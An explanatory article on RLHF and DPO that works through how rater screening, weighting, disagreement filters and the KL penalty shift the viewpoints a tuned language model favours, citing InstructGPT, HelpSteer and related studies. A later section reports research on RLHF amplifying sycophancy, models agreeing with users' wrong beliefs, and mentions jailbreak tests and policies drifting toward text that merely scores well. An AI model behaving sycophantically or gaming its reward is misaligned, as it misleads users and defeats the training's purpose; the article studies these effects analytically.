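# How the weighting of human feedback shapes the viewpoints an AI model learns

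## How human feedback becomes a training signal, and what a contributor's weight is

In language model training, human feedback means people's judgments about a model's responses, which developers use to change how the model responds. A model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. The resulting model reproduces the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. Developers then tune the model, in part by asking people which of two responses they prefer and shifting the model toward the preferred kind. The best-known version of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made it widely known.

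The people who give these judgments disagree with each other, and their judgments rarely count equally. One person may rate thousands of responses and another only a handful. Developers also discard some people's judgments and give extra weight to others'. How much each person's judgments count therefore affects which opinions and moral outlook the finished model favours. A *contributor* is anyone whose judgment enters training, including a user who clicks a thumbs-up. A *rater* is a contributor whom a developer has recruited to compare or score responses.

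### From one comparison to a tuned model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two answers to a user who tells a chatbot they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One is blunt (practise, get some sleep, stop overthinking), and the other is warmer and begins by acknowledging the stress. Suppose a rater picks the warmer one. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response, the rejected response and, in a careful pipeline, the rater's identity. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs.

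No one can ask a rater about every response a model might ever give, so developers train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To connect scores to choices, developers rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores. Write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

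$$\ell = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the score difference into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the warm answer leads by 2 points, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. When raters disagree about the same pair, changing the scores to lower one side's loss raises the other's. If three of four raters prefer the warm answer, the total loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing it is 75%.

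Next comes the *policy*, the language model that developers are tuning. It generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this process drifts toward odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. The distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case the result has a simple form:

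$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $x$ the prompt and $y$ a response. If two responses start out equally likely and differ by 0.2 in score, the better-scoring one ends up 1.2 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 7 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. For this reason Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors in combining raters' judgments can look minor in the reward model but become large in the policy. This last stage uses no information about individual raters, so if some of them count for more, that difference is already in the scores.

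*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a shorter route, which tunes the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its inventors solved the formula above for the reward. That gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the extra term cancels. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes a loss on the policy itself:

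$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons that Lambert reviews. Developers still use it widely because it is much easier to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The two methods hardly differ in how a developer can weight people's feedback, because each adds up one loss term per pair and the developer can multiply that term by any number.

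### Signals that do not come from raters

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods are synthetic, meaning that a strong language model rather than a person picks the better answer in each pair. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a model revise its own answers against a list of written principles and then judge pairs of answers by the same list. Other developers write rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers to a single prompt. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer without any judgment of taste or values.

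Human preference data still has the most influence on style and on subtle preferences that are hard to write down. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* notes that replacing this data with written principles reduces the need for human labelling but makes the model's behaviour depend on the quality of the principles. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that designers who write fairly specific principles build some of their own preferences into them. A variant, Collective Constitutional AI, gives the choice of principles to an outside body that is supposed to represent the public. In either case, far fewer people decide whose judgment counts, and for how much, and they do so earlier in the process.

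### The weight and the effective share

A contributor's *weight* is the factor by which their judgments are multiplied in the training loss. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, write the weighted loss in a form that keeps two things apart, how much a rater should count and how much that rater happened to rate. If rater $i$ made $N_i$ comparisons, the rater's mean loss is the sum of their losses divided by $N_i$:

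$$L_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{comparisons of } i} \ell_j$$

The training loss is then each rater's mean loss times a weight $w_i$, summed over raters and divided by the total weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

One can also read this as a lottery that draws a rater with probability proportional to $w_i$, then draws one of that rater's comparisons at random. With equal weights, every rater is equally likely to be drawn, which Sana and colleagues call "one person, one voice".

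The *effective share* of a contributor or group is the fraction of the total training loss that comes from them after all weights, counts and filters. For one rater it is

$$s_i = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_k w_k L_k}$$

and a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. When all raters have the same mean loss, $L$ drops out and the share is just $w_i / \sum_k w_k$. In DPO this is exactly the situation at the first step. The policy still equals the starting model, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. The shares move later, because a rater whose choices the model predicts badly keeps a higher mean loss and so makes up more of the total. The starting share is the easier one to audit, since anyone with the rating log and the weights can work it out without touching the model.

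Many pipelines leave out the division by $N_i$ and average over all comparisons. That average equals $\sum_i N_i L_i / \sum_i N_i$, which is the weighted loss with each rater weighted by the number of comparisons they made. Frequent raters therefore have more influence, even though nobody decided they should. The table gives the starting shares for three raters.

| Rater | Comparisons made | Share under a plain average | Share with division by count and equal weights |
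|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90% | 33.3% |
| B | 90 | 9% | 33.3% |
| C | 10 | 1% | 33.3% |

The division makes each of C's ten comparisons count 90 times as much as one of A's, so a careless click by C does significant damage. Sana and colleagues allow for capping the weights $w_i$ when a few raters hold too much of the total, but a cap would not change the 90-to-1 ratio between C's comparisons and A's, since the two raters' weights are already equal. Requiring a minimum number of comparisons per rater would help more, but it would exclude the views of people who rate little.

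InstructGPT's developers did correct for volume, but by prompt rather than by contributor. Ranking four responses produces 6 pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so a prompt with nine responses would have contributed six times as much to the loss as one with four. The developers averaged the loss over the pairs within each prompt, so all prompts count equally, but someone who ranks twice as many prompts still has twice the weight.

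### Why a developer might want unequal weights

There are at least three reasons to weight raters unequally. Some raters are more accurate than others. Some groups make up a smaller share of the rater pool than of the population the model should serve. Some people are more affected by a question, or more expert in it, than others. All three reasons are easy to confuse because each is expressed through the same term in the formula, and a weighting scheme that suits one can do harm when a developer applies it to another.

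Some questions put to raters are factual, such as whether a model's answer gives the correct dose of a medicine, and a developer can look up the right answer. If one rater gets 95 of 100 such items right and another gets 70, the developer has a sound reason to trust the first rater more on the next hundred. Having a representative group of raters matters little here, because the correct dose does not depend on how many of them are religious or live in the countryside. A pharmacist's judgment deserves extra weight on this question only because a pharmacist is more likely to be right.

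Suppose 100 raters compare two responses on a contested moral question, whether the law should let a doctor help a terminally ill patient to die. Seventy prefer the response that leans toward permission, and 30 prefer the one that leans toward prohibition. There is no answer key, so a developer who still wants accuracy scores has to use a substitute, and the obvious one is agreement with other raters. If each rater's weight is the fraction of the pool on their side, the majority has a total weight of 70 × 0.7 = 49 and the minority 30 × 0.3 = 9. This raises the majority's effective share from 70% to 84%, and the minority loses almost half its influence only because fewer raters share its view. Coyne makes the general point that checks on agreement suit raters who are all aiming at one standard, but not raters who are meant to reflect a range of views.

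The other two reasons do not need a key. If religious believers are 40% of the population in question but only 20% of the pool, a developer can use a population count to raise their share to 40% without taking any position on assisted dying. Patients and palliative care nurses might have a claim to more than their proportional share. Coyne gives two possible grounds for this: people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, and a small group may deserve some influence even where its numbers would give it almost none. The first ground assumes that there are facts about harm, but the developer does not need to know them already. Neither ground determines how much extra weight to give, and no dataset will settle whether a nurse should count double or tenfold, so somebody has to decide.

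A developer can always create an answer key by declaring their own judgment correct. InstructGPT's developers came close to this when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" and preferred raters who agreed with them. Coyne calls this the extension model of rating, because raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. He thinks it is often the right model for something like tone. The choice is coherent, but "accuracy" then means agreement with the company's judgment, and a developer who weights raters this way cannot also present them as representing the public.

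Giving each person a single weight for every kind of question is therefore too crude. The rater who is weak on doses may belong to a group whose views on assisted dying are scarce in the pool. Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each kind of judgment. He concedes that this takes more computing power and leaves open how much each pipeline should count in the final model.

### Viewpoint skew

*Viewpoint skew* is a difference between what the model has learned to favour and what the target population favours, under a stated aggregation rule. The *target population* is the people whose views the feedback is meant to represent, and the *aggregation rule* turns conflicting judgments into one training signal. Skew is well defined only when both are specified.

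Skew has to be measured against a named population. Sana and colleagues chose US adults and set quotas for seven attributes, including age, education and religion, although their raters came from several countries. A model that matches US adults well could be far from the views of adults in India, and neither comparison is the only correct one. Effective shares alone don't measure skew, because unequal shares change nothing if everyone prefers the same answer, and equal shares don't help if the pool leaves out half the population.

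The aggregation rule can change the result even when the population is fixed and everyone in it votes. Suppose the model has three possible responses to the question about assisted dying: A argues for permission, B sets out both sides, and C argues for prohibition. Of 100 people, 55 prefer A to B and B to C. The other 45 prefer B to C and C to A. Under majority rule A wins, because it beats both B and C by 55 to 45 in head-to-head votes. But ranking the responses by their average win rate against the other two puts B first with 72.5%, followed by A with 55% and C with 22.5%.

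Halpern and colleagues show that ordinary Bradley–Terry training, given unlimited data and a reward model that can score each response separately, ranks responses by that average, a voting rule called the Borda count. If the developer first replaces each set of conflicting votes with the majority's choice, training instead ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. A reward model fitted in the ordinary way to these 100 people, all with the same effective share, would therefore put B first. An auditor would report this as a skew against A if the standard were majority rule, but not if it were the Borda count.

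## Listing the weights a pipeline already contains

Raters' judgments can end up with unequal weights even if the developer never sets any. Each stage between the job advert and the training run keeps a larger share of some people's judgments than of others', and these effects multiply. To find the weights, a developer can choose which groups to compare, such as by country, education or religion, and go through the pipeline in order. For each stage, the developer records what fraction of each group's judgments is kept, or what number the stage multiplies them by.

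### Recruitment and screening

Screening gives everyone who fails it a weight of zero. InstructGPT is an old but well-documented example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model responses, then compared the results with their own. They also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement on flags and rankings, and hired about 40 contractors. A candidate who understood the task but disagreed with OpenAI's researchers about what is offensive was therefore less likely to be selected.

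*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, reports that 53% of the team were from Southeast Asia and 17% from the US, 75% were under 35, and 90% held a degree. Only 19 people answered the questionnaire behind these figures, so the 53% is ten people. The survey found no further information about raters for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. Screening by agreement is also common well beyond OpenAI, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria.

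Recent projects also select raters by their qualifications. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, who needed a relevant degree for science prompts, software experience for code and fluency for prompts in other languages. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, paying doctors and lawyers to train models. Google's "super raters" needed a master's or a PhD, according to a WIRED report quoted by Slashdot, and Google's contractor appears to be using their ratings to train an automatic rater. If so, their standards will still influence ratings after they have left. A degree requirement makes sense for chemistry, but it also changes who judges tone and opinion if the same people rate those prompts.

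None of this shows in the rating log, which contains only people who passed. Suppose two countries supply equal numbers of applicants, and 80% from one pass but only 50% from the other. The raters then split 62% to 38%, and a developer who looks only at the log will take that split as the starting point.

Firms also remove raters after hiring them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that firms supplying OpenAI's contractors dismiss people who use AI to do the work. Other contractors review the work for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. They are told to judge the overall pattern and not to use AI-detection tools, which are considered unreliable. Dismissing someone who pastes in a chatbot's opinion is reasonable, since the work is meant to collect human judgments. But people can also be fast because they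 know what they think, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats a short response time as a sign of a strong preference. An auditor should count removals by group and find out whether the developer also deletes the earlier ratings of anyone removed.

### Written instructions

Instructions to raters can change how they all vote without changing anyone's share of the votes, so a list of shares doesn't show their effect. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a direct answer and 40 prefer a hedged one, and guidelines that favor caution lead 20 raters to switch to the hedged answer. It now wins 60 to 40. To get the same percentages without the guidelines, the developer would have had to add 50 raters who all preferred the hedged answer.

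Something like this may have happened with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility (honesty about what one doesn't know), and they suspected this was partly why the model came to hedge on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

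The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines asked raters of code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those ratings picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on one coding test, where guessing would give 50%. A model that also learned from the general and science ratings reached 66.7%. Wang and colleagues think the guidelines are a likely reason for the lower score, though they didn't train a comparison model on ratings collected without them.

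OpenAI's current guidelines go further into matters of taste. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts, and that internal documents steer them against flattery and against replies in which the chatbot presents itself as human. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the same investigation, adds that the contractors score replies from one to seven and that the targets include fewer emojis and more restrained, professional language. People differ over how warm a chatbot should be, and OpenAI settles much of that in its guidelines before anyone rates a reply. This is close to what Coyne calls the extension model, in which raters apply the designers' judgment.

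One contractor on the project also said that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted each other. Two raters with the same views may therefore vote differently because they worked in different months. Developers should store the guideline version with every rating. To measure an instruction's effect, they can give the same pairs to two similar groups of raters and show the instruction to only one group.

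### Who rates which prompts, and how many

Raters with equal shares of a whole dataset can have very unequal shares of a single topic. To save money, the InstructGPT project had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, and the developers generally told contractors to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to evaluate. Only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgment. With so few of these prompts, and usually one contractor judging each, a handful of contractors could have decided most of what the reward model learned about moral questions while contributing a modest share of the whole dataset. Shares are therefore worth calculating separately for each contested topic.

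The people who write the prompts also matter, since they choose the questions. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's prompts at 200 per user, while customers averaged about five each in the reward model's training set. For most of the project, those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. International Business Times Australia reports that ChatGPT conversations on consumer plans are now eligible for human review unless the user opts out, while those on business and education plans are excluded by default. Anthropic told 404 Media, Cox's outlet, that it reviews conversations only from users who have opted in.

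The next weight is the number of comparisons each person made. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 training prompts, or about 830 prompts each. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples with three to five ratings each, or roughly 19 to 32 ratings per person. The average InstructGPT contractor therefore supplied about 2.5% of the total, and the average HelpSteer3 rater less than 0.02%. These averages don't show how unevenly the work was divided, and a few hundred people can still supply most of the ratings in a pool of thousands.

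### Removing contested items

Filters for disagreement removed about 30% of the response pairs collected for NVIDIA's previous dataset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They kept the three most similar scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were more than 2 points apart. They then averaged the three scores for each remaining pair and excluded the 22% whose average, rounded to the nearest whole number, was zero.

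When exactly three people rate a pair, these rules keep it only if all three prefer the same response. Three scores on the same side are never more than 2 points apart, so the pair is always kept. Scores on opposite sides pass the distance test only if each is −1 or 1, and the average of any such mix rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped.

Applied to the question about assisted dying, where 70% of raters take one side and 30% take the other, this rule would reduce the minority's share to about 7% of the surviving items. Three randomly chosen raters all take the majority side 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all take the minority side 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so the minority side is chosen in 2.7 of every 37 surviving items. Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. If five people give scores of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, the rule discards the two dissenting scores as outliers, and the pair enters training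 as though everyone had agreed.

Wang and colleagues excluded near-zero averages from HelpSteer2-Preference because they regarded them as low-confidence labels that would add noise. That is a fair assumption when a rater has missed an error in one response. They also report that agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first exclusion and to 0.878 after the second, which they take as a sign of reliable data. But removing the disagreements was bound to raise agreement. In their later HelpSteer3 work, which uses nearly the same filter, they note that a wide spread may mean either that raters overlooked something or that the task was "overly subjective". The scores alone can't distinguish the two, so someone has to read a sample of what the filter removed.

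### Strong preferences and the mix of datasets

Some developers give more weight to strong preferences. HelpSteer2-Preference introduced a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies each pair by the strength $m$ of the preference:

$$\ell = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad m \in \{1, 2, 3\}$$

When raters call one response in a pair "much better" than the other, the pair counts three times as much as when they call it "slightly better". This weighting raised the score on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better response, from 91.5 to 92.7.

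People use such scales differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the vendor Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and code prompts, and their scores cluster near −2 and 2. Another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual raters, whose scores cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Multilingual pairs therefore get smaller multipliers, and more of them probably score zero and drop out. They make up 19.9% of the samples but would account for a smaller share of the loss in a model trained on the whole dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid a similar problem with response times by comparing preference strength only within one person's judgments, which requires knowing who made each one.

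The amount of data from each source is the last multiplier. Each language's share of the multilingual samples in HelpSteer3-Preference follows its frequency in an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, so Chinese makes up 30.2% of these samples and Indonesian 2.1%, which is about 0.4% of the whole dataset. The mix can also change which answers a reward model scores highly. NVIDIA trained one reward model on the English subsets and another on the multilingual subset. Both scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's success rate fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. The subsets differ in vendor and prompts as well as language, so this comparison can't identify the cause. It also tests only the effect of length, so a similar effect on opinions would need a separate test.

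### A worked table of effective shares

If every comparison has the same loss, as at the start of DPO training, a group's effective share is

$$s_g = \frac{n_g\, c_g\, k_g\, m_g\, d_g}{\sum_h n_h\, c_h\, k_h\, m_h\, d_h}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of raters in group $g$ after screening, $c_g$ is the average number of comparisons per rater, $k_g$ is the fraction of those comparisons kept after filtering, $m_g$ is the average strength multiplier, and $d_g$ is the number of times training uses each comparison.

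For example, a pool of 100 raters might include 20 people who make 200 comparisons each and 80 who make 25 each. A filter then drops 10% of the frequent raters' comparisons and 40% of the occasional raters'. This example leaves out strength for now and assumes that training uses each remaining comparison once.

| Stage | 20 frequent raters | 80 occasional raters | Frequent raters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
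| People in the pool | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Comparisons collected | 4,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| Comparisons after the filter | 3,600 | 1,200 | 75% |
| Total weight after dividing by each rater's remaining count | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A fifth of the raters account for two thirds of the loss before filtering and three quarters after it. Dividing each rater's loss by their number of comparisons corrects this imbalance, but only if the comparisons are counted after filtering. Raters with no comparisons left contribute nothing to the loss.

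Strength multipliers complicate the correction. If the frequent raters' average multiplier is 2 and the occasional raters' is 1.5, the frequent raters' uncorrected share rises from 75% to 80%. Dividing by each person's number of comparisons leaves them with 25%, because each of their comparisons still carries more weight. To get back to 20%, the developer has to divide by the sum of each person's multipliers.

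Even a perfect correction doesn't restore what the filter removed. An occasional rater who made 25 comparisons has 15 left after filtering. If the ten removed comparisons were the ones where this rater disagreed with everyone else, the remaining 15 mostly repeat what other raters said. The 80 occasional raters then have 80% of the weight but almost no influence on the questions that set them apart. The table should therefore have a row for each contested topic, with the number of items before and after filtering.

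### The records an audit needs

To build the table, a developer needs a rater identifier on every rating, the original scores before averaging, and a log of every removed item with the reason for its removal. The identifier can be a random code. The developer can calculate the counts and the retained fractions from these records. Comparing groups also requires some background information about the raters and, for the screening stage, the number of applicants and passes in each group. The strength multipliers and the number of times training used each dataset should be in the training configuration.

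Public datasets often lack the most basic of these. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an early and widely used set, gives the chosen and rejected conversations in each pair but doesn't identify who chose. The description of HelpSteer2-Preference lists the direction, strength and written justification of each preference, but no rater identifiers. Without identifiers, outsiders can't count each person's comparisons or divide by that count. HelpSteer3-Preference includes the samples that averaged zero, which NVIDIA left out of training, so outsiders can see what that exclusion removed. The release omits the samples with wider disagreement.

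To protect privacy, a developer can keep identifiers out of a public file and still use them internally. Kaufmann and colleagues note that their method needs such metadata only to group the comparisons and can discard it afterwards. A developer could likewise calculate the shares privately and publish the table.

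## Calculating how far a change of weights moves the model

A developer who knows the effective shares can estimate, before training anything, how different shares would change the finished model. The estimate also requires each group's preferences, the starting model's tendencies, and the penalty β for moving away from that model.

### Two groups and two answers

Take the question about assisted dying again, with answer A leaning toward permission and answer B toward prohibition. Suppose the secular raters in a pool prefer A 80% of the time and the religious raters prefer it 30% of the time. Call these rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $s$ be the secular raters' effective share on this question at the start of training. The weighted pool then prefers A at the rate

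$$q = s\,p_1 + (1-s)\,p_2$$

With more groups, $q$ is the sum of each group's share times its rate.

Let $d$ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. A fraction $q$ of the weighted comparisons favor A and the rest favor B, so the average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - q$. Training lowers the loss until the slope reaches zero, which happens when the predicted chance of choosing A equals the pool's actual rate. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of $q$:

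$$d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The tuned policy, as before, multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that this is the best possible policy under the penalty for any finite list of answers. Dividing A's probability by B's gives the odds:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{d/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

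The same calculation applies to DPO, because its ideal solution matches that of penalized reinforcement learning, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) explains. The definition of β in this formula varies between papers. Halpern and colleagues use it for the inverse of the penalty, so a large β means strong optimization in their survey but weak optimization here.

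The table applies the formula to a starting model that gives A and B equally often.

| Secular raters' share | Pool prefers A | Score gap | Policy gives A, β = 1 | Policy gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 35% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 47.5% | 27% |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 2% |

Cutting the secular raters' share from 50% to 35% moves the pool's preference by 7.5 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the same cut moves the policy by 61 points, so a model that usually argued for permission now usually argues for prohibition.

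### How optimization enlarges a small shift

If the starting odds are even, the policy reproduces the pool's split exactly when β is 1 and raises the pool's odds to the tenth power when β is 0.1. An 80 to 20 split, which is odds of 4 to 1, then becomes odds of about a million to one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that standard RLHF and DPO amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. It attributes this to the KL penalty, which favors both variety and text that was likely under the starting model. Lowering β to let the model move further from its starting point therefore also reduces variety. The paper proposes controlling the two separately.

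A change of weights moves the model most when the pool is almost evenly split. Near the 40% row of the table, raising the secular raters' share by one percentage point raises the pool's preference for A by half a point and the policy's by about five points. This makes weights a poor tool for setting how often the model gives each answer. With β = 0.1, a developer who wants the finished model to give A 55% of the time would need to set the secular raters' share at 41%. At 40% the model would give A half the time, and at 42% it would give A 60% of the time. Few developers know their shares that precisely. Raising β would be a more reliable way to get a mixture of answers, though it would also weaken everything else the model learns from feedback.

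Without a KL penalty, the model would learn to give only the best-scoring answer, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the objective itself, since always giving that answer maximizes average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts this tendency, and developers have to tune it carefully. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives a more favorable account of the penalty and proves that it prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. That guarantee is correct but weak, because the remaining probability can be very small. If β were 0.02 and the secular raters' share were 35%, the policy would give A 0.7% of the time, and most users would never see it.

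The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. The formula uses only the ratio $d/\beta$, so a developer who doubles every score must also double β to get the same policy.

### Weights matter only where groups differ

A change in share moves the pool's preference by the change times the difference between the groups:

$$\Delta q = (p_1 - p_2)\,\Delta s$$

If secular raters prefer A 60% of the time and religious raters 50%, cutting the secular share from 50% to 35% lowers the pooled preference for A by only 1.5 points, and the policy's probability of choosing A at β = 0.1 falls from 88% to 80%. An auditor can therefore begin by comparing the groups' preferences topic by topic. Reweighting will barely affect viewpoints on topics where the groups agree, so a long argument over the right weights is only worthwhile for topics where they disagree.

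The weights in the formula also don't measure how much each answer matters to the people choosing it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

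Suppose 80% of the customers are high-income and everyone within a group prefers the same answer. Only 20% of the comparisons then favor including the grant information, and low-income students would need more than half the total weight for that answer to be preferred overall. But if the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and annoys each of the others by 1 point, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so including it is better overall. The comparisons record which answer each person preferred, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also don't treat average benefit as the obvious goal, since a model that defers to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

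### What real training does to the result

The table assumed that the starting model gives A and B equally often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that when the starting model favors one answer by 99 to 1, tuning can end in what it calls preference collapse, where the model discards minority opinions. In the paper's experiments on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the starting probabilities of two responses to the same prompt were often this lopsided, while the reward model's preferences between them were moderate.

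Suppose the starting model favors B over A by 99 to 1. With β = 0.1 and equal shares for the two groups, the trained model gives A only 7% of the time, although 55% of the pool prefers it. For the model to give the two answers equally often, the secular raters' share would have to reach 63%, rather than the 40% needed when the starting model favors neither answer. Two pipelines with the same raters and weights can therefore produce models that favor opposite answers if their starting models differ.

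Some of the imbalance in Llama-2-7B comes from length, since a long text is almost always less probable than a short one. A viewpoint can also be expressed in thousands of wordings, so comparing the probabilities of two particular texts is a poor way to estimate the starting odds for a viewpoint. A developer can get a better estimate by sampling a few hundred responses from the starting model and counting how many take each side.

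The same sample can show which way tuning will move the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study the tendency of models to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. They show that the direction of change depends on the covariance, across the starting model's responses, between agreeing with the user and scoring well. For a small amount of optimization, the model will agree more often if the agreeing responses have a higher mean score than the others. In their experiments such gaps were common, and behavior drifted in every configuration they tried. The mathematics also applies to traits other than sycophancy, so a developer can label the sampled responses as leaning toward permission or prohibition and compare the two groups' mean scores under the old weights and the new ones.

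Limited data makes the measured preference noisy, and optimization amplifies that noise as much as it amplifies a real preference. With 100 independent comparisons on a question, the measured preference has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the true preference for A is 55%, a measurement one standard error too low (50%) leads to a policy that gives A 50% of the time, and a measurement one standard error too high (60%) leads to one that gives A 98% of the time. The uncertainty is larger when the same few raters judge repeatedly, because their judgments are not independent. On a contested topic with few comparisons, the noise can easily exceed the effect of any plausible change in weights.

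Developers usually stop training before it reaches the ideal solution, and many add a regularization term that pulls scores toward each other. Both tend to make the real shift smaller than the calculated one, so the calculation is more reliable for predicting which answer gains than for predicting the exact percentage.

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide a rough check on an actual reward model. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines ratings from people told to pick the more helpful response and people told to pick the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

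| Share of harmlessness ratings | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| About half | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| All | 3.7% | 49.5% |

Giving the harmlessness ratings half the data moved the jailbreak figure slightly more than halfway from one extreme to the other and reduced helpfulness fairly little. The groups differ in their instructions rather than their opinions, and the researchers did not use these scores to tune a chatbot. The experiment still shows that the mix of ratings changes a real reward model substantially, and that some of the things a developer cares about can change much more than others.

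### Three or more answers

With two answers, whichever one more than half the weighted pool prefers gets the higher score. With three or more, the majority's favorite can lose, as it did earlier to the response that set out both sides. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled raters ranks answers by their Borda count, which in terms of effective shares is

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} P(y \succ z), \qquad P(y \succ z) = \sum_i s_i \,\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } z\,]$$

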